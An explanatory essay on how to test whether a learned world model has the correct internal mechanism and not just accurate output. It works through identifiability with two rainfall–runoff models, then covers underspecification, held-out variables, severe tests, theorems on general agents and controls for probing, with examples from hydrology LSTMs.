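# Testing whether a learned world model has the right internal mechanism

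## Why accurate output does not establish the mechanism

A world model is a learned model that represents the state of an environment and how that state changes. Engineers build some world models deliberately, so that a robot or game-playing program can try out actions internally before taking them. Others form inside networks trained for a different task, such as predicting the next move in a board game. The idea goes back at least to 1943, when the psychologist Kenneth Craik proposed that organisms carry "working models" of the physical world and test possible actions on them. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026), a perspective article from Shanghai AI Laboratory, traces this history and notes that AI researchers still haven't agreed on what the term covers.

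A simulator is any model run forward to see what a system would do, whether a person wrote its equations or a network learned them. The state of a system is the set of variables that, together with future inputs, determine what it does next. For a swinging pendulum, these are the angle and the velocity. A single photograph shows only the angle, so it does not give the full state. A model's mechanism is the set of internal variables, and the rules linking them, that produce its output.

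Researchers mostly judge learned models by their output. That is a poor guide to mechanism, since quite different mechanisms can produce the same output.

### When a network contains a world model

Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, give a testable definition of a world model. A network has access to a world W only through data. It converts the data into internal activations Z, then computes an output from them. Z contains a world model M if some simple function g, usually a linear one, maps the activations to the same M that one would get by simplifying W directly. M is then a simplified image of the process that generated the data. In their example of a robot vacuum cleaner, W is a real living room, the data are pictures from the robot's camera, and M is the robot's position on a floor plan.

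The function g must be simple because a complex one could compute the floor plan itself from whatever information the activations preserved, and the finding would then be about g rather than the network. To exclude trivial cases, Li and colleagues also require that no equally simple function can recover M from the raw data or from the output. Testing a separate condition, that the network's later layers use M, requires an experiment that changes the activations.

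Accuracy is not part of this definition. A lookup table indexed by the moves so far could predict every next board in tic-tac-toe without error, but Li and colleagues think it is unhelpful to call such a table a model of the game. They also limit their criteria to the state and leave the effects of actions to later work. A mechanism includes the rules that determine how one state leads to the next, so a model can meet their criteria for the state and still have the wrong rules.

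### Two soils, one river

Rain falls on a river's catchment at R millimetres a day. A share a of it gets into the soil, which holds S millimetres of water. The soil loses water at a rate k, and part of that loss, at a rate c, reaches the river as flow Q:

dS/dt = aR − kS

Q = cS

Since k covers everything that leaves the soil and c covers only the part that reaches the river, k − c is the part that leaks into the rock below.

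Two models of this catchment both have k = 0.2 a day. Model A has a = 1 and c = 0.1, so all the rain enters the soil and half the water that leaves the soil leaks away. Model B has a = 0.5 and c = 0.2, so half the rain never reaches the soil (for example, because leaves catch it and it evaporates) and nothing leaks.

Multiplying the first equation by c and writing Q for cS gives dQ/dt = acR − kQ. This equation does not contain storage, and a and c appear only as a product. That product is 0.1 in both models (1 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.2) and k is the same, so A and B have the same equation for flow. If A starts with twice as much storage as B, the two flows start equal and stay identical for any rain series. With other starting values, the gap between the flows shrinks by about 18% a day.

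Under steady rain of 10 mm a day, storage settles at S = aR/k, where gains equal losses. This is 50 mm for A and 25 mm for B.

| Steady rain of 10 mm a day | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| River flow (mm a day) | 5 | 5 |
| Water in the soil (mm) | 50 | 25 |
| Leakage (mm a day) | 5 | 0 |
| Rain that never reaches the soil (mm a day) | 0 | 5 |
| River flow after sealing the leak | 10 | 5 |
| River flow after removing the leaves | 5 | 10 |

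Sealing the leak makes k equal to c. In A, this lowers k from 0.2 to 0.1, so storage rises to 100 mm and the river carries all 10 mm of the rain. B has no leak, so its flow stays at 5 mm. Removing the leaves, which sets a to 1, doubles the flow in B but changes nothing in A.

Suppose a hydrologist fits both models to ten years of river flow and checks them on the eleventh. The eleventh year supplies held-out examples, which are new instances of a quantity already used in the fitting. A and B will either both pass that check or both fail it. Soil storage is a held-out variable, which is a different kind of quantity that the proposed mechanism implies and whose values nobody used to train, tune or select the model. If the catchment holds 50 mm, the first day's reading from a soil sensor is enough to choose A over B.

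The definition includes "select" because a hydrologist who tries fifty models and keeps the one that best matches the sensor has turned soil storage into a fitted variable. The sensor also has to measure the amount of water stored. A's storage is exactly twice B's every day, so readings that only track whether the soil is getting wetter or drier would correlate equally well with both.

### Why more of the same data cannot help

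Models A and B get the same score on any comparison of predicted and measured flow, because they predict the same flow. A longer record, data from a wetter decade or a better flow gauge would give more precise estimates of the product ac and the rate k, but would not determine a and c separately. The rain that enters the soil cannot exceed the rain that falls, and the river cannot receive more than the soil loses, so a must lie between 0.5 and 1. Models A and B are the two ends of that range. Even with a century of perfect flow data, the steady storage could be anywhere from 25 to 50 mm, and the flow after sealing the leak could be anywhere from 5 to 10 mm a day.

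Modellers call a parameter identifiable if infinitely many observations would, in principle, reveal its true value (*Discovering Causal Relations and Equations from Data*, 2023). *An efficient numerical model for liquid water uptake in porous material* (2019) gives a formal definition, under which a parameter is identifiable if any two parameter sets that produce the same observable output at all times must agree on its value. By this test, k and the product ac are identifiable from flow, but a and c separately are not.

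Unlike the soil models, models that agree at first can sometimes be told apart by waiting for more of the same data. In the textbook model of an epidemic, early infections grow at the rate β − 1/D, where β is the transmission rate and D is the infectious period. A disease with β = 0.3 and D = 10 days and another with β = 0.4 and D = 5 days both grow at a rate of 0.2 per day at first. Without countermeasures, the first peaks with about 30% of the population infected at once and the second with about 15%. The later weeks of the infection curve would distinguish them, but by then the forecast has lost most of its use.

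The example also shows that finding the right state inside a model does not establish that its mechanism is right. If the real catchment works like A, B's storage is always half the true value, so a linear function fitted to soil measurements would recover the true value every day by doubling it. B therefore contains the true soil storage by the basic definition of Li and colleagues, although it fails their condition about the output because storage is already a multiple of flow. But B has no leak, so it wrongly predicts what would happen if the real catchment's leak were sealed.

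Hydrologists have long called this equifinality. According to *A calibration framework for high-resolution hydrological models* (2020), it arises even with perfect data and a correct model structure if enough parameters interact, and it means that a simulated streamflow may be "right for the wrong reasons". Adding a neural network to the physics does not remove it. *Non-Interfering Asymmetric AdamW Updates for Constrained Exploration of Equifinality in Hybrid Models* (2026) describes a model of the water and carbon cycles in which networks set the parameters of physical equations. The model is fitted to total evaporation from land, among other variables, but not to how much of that water is given off by plants, evaporates from soil or evaporates off wet leaves. Many different splits therefore remain possible after training.

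### Underspecification

*Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2022) describes the general form of the problem. It calls a machine-learning pipeline underspecified when the pipeline can return many distinct predictors that do equally well on the test data, which are usually held-out examples from the same source as the training data. A pipeline here is the full procedure for training and validating a predictor.

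The main experiment summarized in *How Underspecification Presents Challenges for Machine Learning* (D'Amour and Heller, 2021) used fifty copies of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. The copies had the same design and training photographs and differed only in the random seed, which sets the network's starting weights and the order in which it receives the data. Their accuracy was nearly equal on the ordinary test photographs of ImageNet, a large benchmark of labelled pictures. They were then tested on ImageNet-C, which has the same photographs with blur, pixelation and similar damage. The summary reports that, on some kinds of damage, accuracy varied between the copies by orders of magnitude more than it had on clean photographs. A larger model with prior training on 300 million images behaved in much the same way when the seed changed only at the last stage of training.

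The blurred-photograph case establishes less than the soil sensor case. The networks still had to produce the same kind of output, a label, under new conditions. Nobody in that experiment examined how the networks differed internally, so the difference in their functions is inferred from the difference in their behaviour. Another of the team's cases comes closer to showing a difference in mechanism. In models that predict acute kidney injury from hospital records, underspecification affected how much the predictions relied on the patient's physiology and how much they relied on signs of how the hospital operates.

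When the data leave several functions possible, the one a learner adopts depends on its inductive bias. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad, in *Predicting is not Understanding*, deliberately built this ambiguity into a test. Each training image was a collage of four tiles: a handwritten 0 or 1, a car or a truck, a pullover or a coat, and a photographed 0 or 1. The label always agreed with all four, so a learner could rely on any tile or on all of them. The researchers then scrambled three tiles at a time, so that only one still matched the label. A network with ordinary training scored about 99% when that tile was the handwritten digit and about 50%, which is chance, when it was any other. It had learned to depend on a few pixels of the handwritten digit, the easiest tile. This was consistent with the training set, and would have remained so with a million more collages of the same kind.

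Success at a task, like accuracy on a test set, does not establish that a world model has the right internal mechanism. In *Understanding the Limits of Latent World Models*, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider (2026) examined agents that learn a world model and use it to control simple simulated machines. They had each world model predict its own internal variables over a recorded series of actions, then compared these predictions with the internal variables the same model inferred from what actually happened. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, two leading agents of this type, could solve their tasks even when this agreement was very low. The researchers suggest that the parts of the agent that choose and value actions may make up for errors in the world model.

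A more faithful world model can also perform worse on a task. *world2vec* (Schmidt, Gonzalez Laiz and colleagues, 2026), from the same group, presents a world model that scored 98% on this measure one second ahead, averaged over three machines, against 52% for DreamerV3 and 16% for TD-MPC2. On one of those machines, a cart that has to keep a pole upright, the new model earned 232 of a possible 1,000 points, while the other two earned about 900, so ranking the three by points would put the most faithful model last. The comparison was uneven because DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from reward, while the new model learned only from recordings of random actions.

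### When a wrong mechanism matters

For some purposes, the mechanism doesn't matter. A flood-warning office that wants to predict tomorrow's flow from today's rain can use either A or B, because they give the same forecast even for a storm twice as heavy as any on record. The office would gain nothing by spending money on soil sensors. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) similarly holds that a learned model's internal state need not equal the physical state, and that whether it is adequate depends on the question the model is asked.

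Assuming "unchanged conditions" means assuming that a, c and k each stay the same, and the flow record can't show which of them is about to change. Conditions can change gradually, as trees grow and leaks widen, or suddenly, as when a fire strips the hillside. Models A and B have identical prediction records up to the day of the fire, but afterwards A predicts the same flow as before and B predicts twice as much.

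An error about the mechanism matters more when someone is choosing which part of the system to change. A water authority that trusts A will pay to seal the leak and expect the river to double. If B is right, the money is wasted. Robots and other agents that plan with a world model often face the same risk, since each action they consider is an intervention on the environment. Their plans depend on the model correctly predicting the effects of actions that nobody has yet taken.

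Scientists care about the mechanism for its own sake. A perfect flow forecast does not settle where half the rain in the catchment goes. Kepler's laws similarly described the paths of the planets without identifying the force behind them, which Newton later found. Even a correct mechanism may not explain the outcome. Gupta and Pruthi (2026), in *Beyond World Models*, borrow a thought experiment from Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of falling dominoes that tests whether a number is prime. A world model could track every domino and correctly predict that a certain one stays standing when the input is 641. It stays standing because 641 is prime, but a complete record of which dominoes fell would not contain that fact.

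## Choosing predictions that a wrong mechanism would fail

A reading of soil storage could separate the two catchment models because they gave different values for it. For any other model, a researcher has to work out which measurement would do the same job. The procedure has four steps:

1. Write down the proposed mechanism: which variables make up the state, and which rules link them.
2. Name the best rival, meaning the most plausible wrong mechanism that gives the same output on the training data.
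3. Derive a quantity for which the two mechanisms give different values.
4. Decide which result will count as a pass, and record the decision before looking at any results.

### An example from a video game

Some programs learn about actions from video alone, such as recordings of a platform game with no record of which buttons the player pressed. One network compares each frame with the next and produces a code. A second network predicts the later frame from the earlier frame and the code. Training adjusts both networks until the predictions are accurate. The proposed mechanism is that the code stands for the button the player pressed.

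*On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) describes a rival mechanism that fits the recordings perfectly, in which the code is a copy of the later frame and the second network outputs that copy. To detect this, a researcher can take the code from a moment when the player jumped and combine it with a frame from another part of the game. The character will jump in the new place if the code means "jump", but the network will output the old picture if the code is a copy.

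Copying is easy to beat, so passing this test is only weak evidence that a model has the right mechanism. A harder comparison is with a code that records how far the character moved. On open ground, "press right" and "shift ten pixels to the right" predict the same frame. When a wall blocks the character's way, the predictions differ, because the button has no effect and the shift puts the character inside the wall. The test should therefore use frames in which the character stands against a wall. Setting a pass mark before the test, for example that the prediction matches the real game in at least 90 of 100 such frames, keeps a researcher from deciding afterwards that 70 is good enough.

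Sometimes the recordings can't supply the test. If the player always presses the same button in the same situation, the second network can ignore the code and still predict every frame. *Dual-Frontier* (2026) proves a similar result for agents that plan with a world model. It constructs a family of environments in which the agent's recorded episodes look identical, no matter how many are collected, even though the world model accounts for a different share of the agent's shortfall in each environment. The world model can be exact for everything the agent has visited, with all the ambiguity in actions the agent never tried.

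*On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models* (2026) analyzes what varied actions add when the next state is a linear function of the present state and the action, plus noise. It treats recovering the state and recovering the transition rule as separate problems. When the recorded actions vary enough, which in the game requires pressing the other buttons, the guarantee for the rule extends to every combination of state and action, including those not in the recordings.

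### Four claims that need different tests

Suppose a game has a locked door that opens only for a character who has the key, and the key vanishes from the screen when the character picks it up. Players rarely walk up to the door without the key, so a network could predict nearly every recorded frame with the wrong rule that the door opens whenever a character walks up to it.

| Claim about the key | Test | What a pass leaves open |
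|---|---|---|
| The information is present | Train a probe on labelled moments to read "has the key" from the activations | The probe may have worked it out for itself, and the network may ignore it |
| It can be read without labels | Take the variable designated for the key at face value | The network may still ignore it |
| The model uses it | Switch the variable and see whether the predictions change | The predictions may change in the wrong way |
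| It responds correctly to change | Switch the variable and compare the predictions with the real game after the same change | The model may respond wrongly to other changes |

A network with the wrong rule about doors could pass both reading tests. It might keep a record of the character picking up the key only because it keeps much of what was on the screen, and never use that record when predicting what happens at the door. Switching the variable would reveal this, because the network would predict that the door opens either way. If it predicted that the door vanished instead of opening, it would be using the variable but with the wrong rule.

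### What makes a good held-out variable

The test needs a measurement of the variable that is independent of both the model and its training data. Many published evaporation maps don't meet this requirement because they are the outputs of other models that run on weather data. A learned model of the water cycle may agree with such a map because both make the same mistake. Video researchers have the same problem when they take the "true" distance of each object from a second network trained on similar footage.

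The variable should also be hard to compute from the fitted output. If a model predicts a planet's position every day, the planet's speed can be calculated by subtracting successive positions, whatever mechanism the model uses. Getting the speed right therefore adds almost no evidence about the model's mechanism.

This condition depends on how the researcher reads the variable. In both catchment models, storage is a fixed multiple of flow, so a probe trained on soil measurements would succeed with either model, and even with the flow alone. A direct readout in millimetres can still distinguish the models, because it isn't fitted to measurements that would supply the multiple. Researchers who use a trained probe should train the same kind of probe on the fitted output alone to check whether it does as well.

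Finally, nobody may use the variable to tune or select the model. Researchers can easily break this condition without noticing. They may try a probe on every layer of a network and report the best layer. They may choose an architecture because the previous one got the variable wrong. The training data of a large pretrained network may also include the variable's values. Choosing the layer on half of the measurements and scoring it on the other half guards against rewarding a layer that did well by chance, but the choice still depends on the variable, so a clean test needs a different one.

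### Precedents in philosophy, ecology and economics

The philosopher John Worrall calls evidence "use-novel" if nobody used it to construct the theory it supports, even if it was known beforehand. Astronomers had known for decades before 1915 that Mercury's orbit turns slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. General relativity gives the right figure, and it has no adjustable constant that Einstein could have set to get it. But Einstein had abandoned an earlier version of the theory partly because it gave the wrong figure for Mercury, so he did use this evidence to some extent in choosing the final one.

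According to the philosopher Deborah Mayo, a hypothesis passes a severe test if it agrees with the data and would very probably have agreed less well had it been false. Use-novelty alone doesn't make a test severe. In the game, the copying network would fail a test on transplanted jumps, but the shifting network would pass one on open ground, even if it had never trained on such frames.

Ecologists call their version pattern-oriented modelling, which Volker Grimm and colleagues set out in 2005. They compare a model with several patterns seen in nature, reject it if it fails to reproduce them, and use further patterns to choose between the remaining models. In *Validating Idealized Models*, Weisberg discusses the approach alongside two models of the beech forests that once covered much of central Europe. Ecologists wanted to know why these forests formed a mosaic of patches at different stages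 of growth.

The earlier model, by Christian Wissel, divides the forest into squares. Each square passes from open ground to birch, then to mixed forest, then to mature beech, and back to open ground when the old beech dies. With only these rules, a forest that started in a single stage would stay uniform. Wissel added a rule that when an old beech falls, its neighbour to the north dies in the following years because the sun strikes its trunk. From a random start, the model then produces a mosaic of stages.

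The later model, BEFORE, adds height, crown width, and storms that topple the tallest trees. Its designers pointed out that the mosaic and the local cycles of growth emerged without being built into the rules. This is good evidence that the rules can produce the mosaic, but weak evidence that they are the right rules, since Wissel's model produces a mosaic too.

Other predictions separate the two models better. In BEFORE, storms synchronise neighbouring plots but not the forest as a whole, and the effects of an extreme storm last about a hundred years. Wissel's model contains no storms, so it can't predict either. His sunlight rule implies that gaps should spread northwards, which a forester could check against the dates when neighbouring trees died.

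Pattern-oriented modelling can also end up fitting a model to the patterns meant to test it. Weisberg describes ecologists making small changes to a model until it reproduces one pattern, then moving on to another. Each pattern used this way is a fitted variable, so only a pattern that the latest version reproduces without further changes can count as a test.

Economists make a related distinction between targeted and untargeted moments, where a moment is a summary statistic such as average hours worked or the share of wealth held by the richest 1%. They set a model's parameters to match the targeted moments, then check the model against the untargeted ones. Simple models of household saving, for example, can match a country's total wealth while giving the richest households far too small a share. But "untargeted" usually means only that the economist didn't use the statistic to set the parameters.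 If everyone in the field already knows the wealth figures, that knowledge may well have influenced the choice of model.

### Does it matter how a theory came to fit?

John Maynard Keynes, among others, thought that it makes no difference whether a theory predicted the evidence or was built to accommodate it. The theory, the evidence and the logical relation between them are the same in both cases, so on this view it doesn't matter how the theorist arrived at the theory.

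Most people feel that it matters whether a theory predicted the evidence or was built to accommodate it. *State of the field*, a review of the debate, considers a scientist who passes off evidence she already had as a successful prediction. This looks like cheating, and a natural explanation is that she is claiming more support for her theory than she has. That explanation only works if accommodating evidence supports a theory less than predicting it does.

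In *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting*, Hitchcock and Sober (2004) reply to the objection but concede part of it. A theorist who accommodates data may overfit by adding enough adjustable parts to match the accidents of one dataset along with its real regularities. A successful prediction is evidence that she has avoided this. They suggest that accommodation is defective only when it has no guard against overfitting. With a guard, it matters much less whether she saw the data before building the theory.

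That seems right, but overfitting isn't the main danger for world models. The two catchment models are equally simple, so a penalty for complexity wouldn't distinguish them. Fitting the model to soil measurements as well would, and that is accommodation. It would be a good way to learn how much water leaks away, but a poor way to test whether the catchment behaves like a single store of water, since an adjustable leak can absorb some of the error if it doesn't. The value of a test depends on how hard it is for a wrong mechanism to pass, and tuning a model until it passes makes that very easy.

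### How much a pass is worth

Bayes' rule turns this into a number. Take a researcher who gives the proposed mechanism a 0.3 chance of being right before the test. The right mechanism would pass with probability 0.9, because noisy measurements sometimes make it fail. Let f be the probability that a wrong mechanism passes. After a pass, the chance that the mechanism is right is:

P(right | pass) = (0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × f)

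| Chance that a wrong mechanism passes (f) | Chance of being right after a pass | Chance of being right after a fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
| 0.05 | 0.89 | 0.04 |

When f is 0.6, a pass raises the researcher's probability that the mechanism is right only from 0.3 to 0.39. A pass raises it far more when f is 0.05, although the model's score may be identical. In the top row, wrong mechanisms pass as often as the right one, so the result doesn't help distinguish them.

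Few papers report f, but a researcher can estimate it by training twenty networks that reproduce the fitted output through a different mechanism and counting how many pass. With only twenty networks, f could still be as high as 14% at the 95% confidence level even if none passes, and a model that passes would then have a 0.73 chance of having the right mechanism. The estimate also depends on which mechanisms the networks use. Twenty copying networks would all fail the jump test, but that wouldn't show how a shifting network would do.

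A stricter pass mark lowers f, but it also makes the right mechanism fail more often. If the right mechanism passes half the time and wrong ones pass 1% of the time, a pass raises the chance that the model has the right mechanism to 0.96. A fail lowers it only to 0.18, so a researcher who treats a fail as a refutation could easily throw out a correct model. Combining several tests needs further care, because a wrong mechanism that passes one may be likely to pass the others.

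### When success does force an accurate model

Ordinary accuracy doesn't show which mechanism a model has learned, but success across a broad enough range of tasks does limit what an agent could have learned. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) prove in *General agents contain world models* (titled *General agents need world models* in the conference version) that such an agent must have learned an accurate model of how its environment changes.

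The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The probabilities of moving between states stay fixed over time. The agent sees the full state and always makes the same choice in the same circumstances. Each goal is a sequence of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For every goal with at most n sub-goals in each sequence, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest possible. With δ = 0.5, it succeeds at least half as often as the best possible agent would.

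Let P be the true probability that a certain action in a certain state leads to a certain next state. The agent's choices then determine an estimate P̂ with

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

The estimate improves as the agent handles deeper goals or fails less often. For any δ below 1, a large enough n makes the error as small as one likes.

In the proof, the researcher offers the agent a series of bets. Suppose a robot faces a sticky door that opens on 30% of pushes and then swings shut. The robot can either turn left first and then try to open the door at most k times in 50 pushes, or turn right first and then try to open it more than k times. Its first move reveals which goal it chose. When k is small, the robot should bet on more than k openings. As the researcher raises k, the robot should switch once "at most k" becomes the likelier outcome. A perfect agent switches at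 k = 15, and 15/50 matches the door's 30% chance of opening.

Fifty pushes make a goal of depth 101, because each push counts as two sub-goals and the first turn as one. With δ = 0.5, the bound guarantees an error below about 0.09. The binomial probabilities for this door give a tighter limit. A robot with δ = 0.5 must switch at 14, 15 or 16, so the estimate lies between 0.28 and 0.32. The researcher doesn't need labels, a probe or access to the robot's internal activations.

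The goals have to extend beyond the next step. Richens and colleagues also prove that if an agent is perfect at one-step goals, its choices do not limit what the transition probabilities could be. Such an agent needs to know only which action is best. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal, whatever the probabilities were.

They tried the method on random environments with 20 states and 5 actions. The agents learned from between 500 and 10,000 random steps, and every agent failed completely at some goals, which breaks the theorem's assumption. The method still worked fairly well. At goal depth 100, the average error fell from 0.156 for the least experienced agents to 0.032 for the most experienced. Ten thousand steps give about 100 tries of each action in each state, and estimating a probability of 0.2 from 100 tries gives an average error of about 0.03, so the method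 seems to have recovered most of what those agents had learned. However, all the agents planned with an explicit model. The experiment therefore shows that the method can recover such a model from behaviour, but only the proof supports the claim about agents without one.

### What the theorem leaves undetermined

Bets on the most likely outcome may not show whether a robot has learned that a rare event can happen. If the door opened on only 1% of pushes, a robot with a perfect model would bet on no openings in 50 pushes, because the chance of none is 61%. It would make the same bet if the door never opened. Yet a rare event, such as a dam failing, may be the one that matters most.

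The theorem also requires competence at every goal up to a given depth, although its proof uses only a small set of them. In *World Models in Pieces*, Lu, Wu and colleagues (2026) prove that any imperfect agent whose choices depend only on the goal and the current state falls below any fixed standard on some sufficiently deep goal. They therefore certify one transition at a time. For goals of depth 100, their bound on the error was 0.67 percentage points, compared with 5.31 for the earlier theorem. In a maze of 625 cells, an agent reliably fetched a key and opened a door at certified transitions, but often got stuck in loops when it had to find a pen and paper at uncertified ones.

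To use their certificate, the tester must already know the true transition probability or have a good estimate of it. Lu and colleagues show that when an agent performs badly, one can construct a false environment in which the same behaviour looks competent. An observer who sees only the behaviour can't rule that environment out.

An agent that predicts the effects of its actions may also not know what causes what within a single time step. If the state records both rain and a wet road once an hour, an agent can predict both after any action without knowing which causes the other. Richens and colleagues contrast this with an earlier result by two of them, which showed that an agent that adapts to enough changes in the environment itself must have learned a causal model, and so must know more than an agent that achieves many goals in one unchanged environment.

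Hidden variables are a harder problem because the original theorem covers only agents that see the full state. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, extends it to agents that see only part of the state and to agents that choose at random. The extension holds even if every state looks the same to the agent, because the goals still refer to the real states. The agent can act at random after its first move, but it must know the probabilities to choose the option more likely to succeed, and it may achieve a goal without finding out. Cifuentes notes that if the goals refer only to what the agent observes, it can be optimal without knowing the underlying world. For example, an agent graded only on river flow may not need to know what is in the soil.

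Even where the theorem applies in full, it establishes only that the agent's behaviour encodes the transition probabilities, not whether the agent plans with them or which internal variables carry them. *Math for AI safety* (2026) asks whether two models that predict identically must have internal variables that translate into one another. As a first answer, it cites Wentworth and Lorell's work on "natural latents", which gives conditions under which the variables must translate.

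## Comparing internal variables with measurements the model never saw

After choosing a held-out variable, a researcher has to find its value inside the model. Some models have an internal variable that their designers meant to represent the quantity, and the researcher can read it directly. Most neural networks have no such variable, so the researcher has to train a probe to look for the information. The two methods can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model.

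### Direct readouts

A direct readout takes a designated internal variable at face value. In catchment model B, that variable is the soil storage S, in millimetres. The researcher runs the model on the recorded rain, notes S for each day and compares it with the soil sensor, without adjusting anything to make them agree. A common score is

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where y is the measured value, ŷ is the model's value and ȳ is the average measurement. A perfect match scores 1, a model that always gives the average scores 0, and there is no lower limit.

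Suppose the real catchment works like model A and stores 50 mm on average, with a standard deviation of 10 mm. B's storage is always half the true value, so its R² is −5.5 even though its correlation with the true storage is 1. A researcher who reports only the correlation would not notice that B stores 25 mm too little on average.

### Training a linear probe

A linear probe predicts the held-out variable as a weighted sum of the network's activations. Suppose a network has learned to predict river flow from weather, and a soil sensor has run for ten years. The researcher then does the following:

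1. Freeze the network, run it on the ten years of weather, and record its activations for each day as a vector h.
2. Pair each h with that day's soil measurement y.
3. Split the record by time, for example into six years for fitting, two for tuning and two for testing.
4. Fit the weights w on the six years, once for each of several values of a penalty λ.
5. Keep the λ that does best on the two tuning years.
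6. Compute R² on the two test years.

Ridge regression, a standard way of fitting the weights, minimises

Σ(y − w·h)² + λ‖w‖²

The sum measures the error, and the other term penalises large weights. After subtracting the averages of y and h over the fitting years, the solution is

w = (HᵀH + λI)⁻¹Hᵀy

where H has one row of activations for each day and I is the identity matrix. With a single activation, this becomes w = Σhy / (Σh² + λ). If Σhy is 80 and Σh² is 100, the weight is 0.8 without a penalty and 0.4 with λ = 100. The penalty matters because a network may have thousands of activations and the researcher only a few hundred measurements. Without it, the probe could match the fitting years exactly by combining noise.

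The days have to be split chronologically because the soil is nearly as wet on 4 June as on 3 June. Assigning days at random would put near copies of the test days into the fitting data.

Such a probe would score close to 1 on model B, where the direct readout scored −5.5, because it would learn the missing factor of two from the labels.

### What a good score has to beat

A probe can also score well on a network that has learned nothing about soil. Soil moisture is roughly a total of recent rain in which older rain counts less, so a probe that receives the past year's daily weather can compute much of that total from the raw inputs. The researcher should train the same kind of probe on those inputs and report how much the network's activations improve the prediction.

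An untrained network can be a stronger baseline, especially if it has a memory. A long short-term memory network (LSTM) reads a sequence one step at a time and carries a set of numbers, called memory cells, from each step to the next. Even with random weights, these cells can hold a fading trace of past rain. *MC-LSTM* (Hoedt, Kratzert and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work in which an LSTM with random weights predicted time series well after researchers trained only a linear output layer, which is the same as fitting a linear probe to the frozen activations.

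Good probe performance at new sites is further evidence that the model's internal variable corresponds to the measured one. If catchments differ in average wetness, a probe may simply identify each catchment from the model's activations and predict its average. Fitting the probe on some catchments and testing it on others prevents this. Fitting it on wet years and testing it on a drought shows whether the relation between activations and wetness holds outside the usual range.

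In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) devised a control for a probe's ability to memorise. They probed ELMo, a language model, for each word's part of speech. For the control task, they randomly assigned each word in the vocabulary one of 45 tags, so "river" might count as a verb wherever it appeared. A probe could get these tags right only by recognising each word and memorising its tag.

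Selectivity is the gap between a probe's real score and its control score. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real tags and 71.2% on the random ones. A small neural network used as a probe scored 97.3% and 92.8%, so its high score on the real tags is weak evidence about ELMo. Shrinking that probe's hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 barely changed its real score, to 97.2%, but cut its control score to 80.6%. Comparing layers by selectivity instead of accuracy can also reverse their ranking. Linear probes scored slightly higher on ELMo's first layer than on its second, but were more selective on the second.

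Other researchers dispute how much selectivity reveals. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, a 2020 critique, notes that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but always has the same random tag in the control task. The control task is therefore a poor match for the real one, because its best solution is pure memorisation. In *Probing via Prompting* (2022), one probe scored 74.5% on random tags, which made it look the least selective of those compared, but the paper's other evidence suggested the opposite. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposes counting the bits needed to send the labels to someone who already has the activations, including the bits needed to describe the probe.

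Which labels to shuffle depends on which shortcut the probe might use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) used probes to predict which internal states of a language model would restore a correct answer when transplanted. States from early in a chain of reasoning worked more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position, and all 50 probes in the main analysis beat this control. For soil, one would swap readings from the same date, such as 3 June, between years. If a probe trained on the swapped readings does nearly as well as the real one, most of the real probe's score comes from detecting the date.

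*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activations encode the property. But high selectivity doesn't show that the encoding came from training, because a selective probe might do equally well on the raw weather data. The random-label control therefore can't replace the other controls.

### Information without use

A probe that passes every control still shows only that the activations contain the information, not that the model uses it. For example, a network might have two activations, h₁ and h₂, and predict flow as 3h₁. If h₂ equals the soil moisture, a probe will recover soil moisture perfectly, but changing h₂ would not change the predicted flow.

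The same limit applies to probes that read board positions from networks trained on game moves. A low score is also ambiguous, because the network may store the variable in a form that a linear probe can't read.

### Snow and soil in river-flow networks

Hydrologists have looked inside LSTMs trained to predict discharge, the volume of water flowing down a river, for cells that track stored water. Kratzert, Herrnegger and colleagues (2019), in *NeuralHydrology*, trained a separate LSTM with ten memory cells for each of two river basins, only one of which gets snow. The networks received a year of daily weather and learned to predict the next discharge value. Several cells correlated strongly with water in the soil, and in the snowy basin some also correlated with the amount of snow.

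They then estimated how much each input contributed to the cell that best matched snow. In the example they show, precipitation raised the cell's value and sunshine lowered it, but both mattered only at temperatures near or below freezing. During the spring melt, the discharge prediction depended on about 140 to 150 days of past weather, compared with fewer than 20 in summer. This pattern is better evidence for a store of snow than the correlation alone, because anything that rises in winter and falls in summer will correlate with snow.

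The snow and soil values came from a hydrological model because the dataset contained no measurements of them. Kratzert and colleagues call this "far from optimal". They also had no designated snow cell, so they compared every cell with the modelled stores and showed only correlations above 0.5. They could not explain why the cells matched deep storage more closely in the basin where groundwater supplied a smaller share of the flow (44% against 66%).

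Hoedt and colleagues built an LSTM whose memory cells hold actual amounts of water. If x is the day's rain and c is the water already in the cells, the network computes

m = Rc + ix

stored water = (1 − o)m

released water = om

The fractions in i divide the rain among the cells, R moves water between cells without changing the total, and o sets the fraction that each cell releases. No water can appear or disappear, so each cell's value is an amount of water that a researcher could compare directly with a measurement.

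The researchers added up four cells of a network that had received no snow data and compared the total with modelled snow in a single basin. The correlation was at least 0.91 according to their text, but at least 0.8 according to the figure's caption. On a measure with the same formula as R², the network's median score for river flow across 447 basins was 0.744, slightly below the ordinary LSTM's 0.763.

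A model can conserve water and still put it in the wrong place. Both catchment models also conserve water, but they differ in where they send half the rain. Hoedt and colleagues' network can also learn to keep surplus water in a cell that never releases it. A good snow curve is therefore weaker evidence when it comes from four cells that happen to add up to it than when it comes from one cell that the designers had assigned to snow beforehand.

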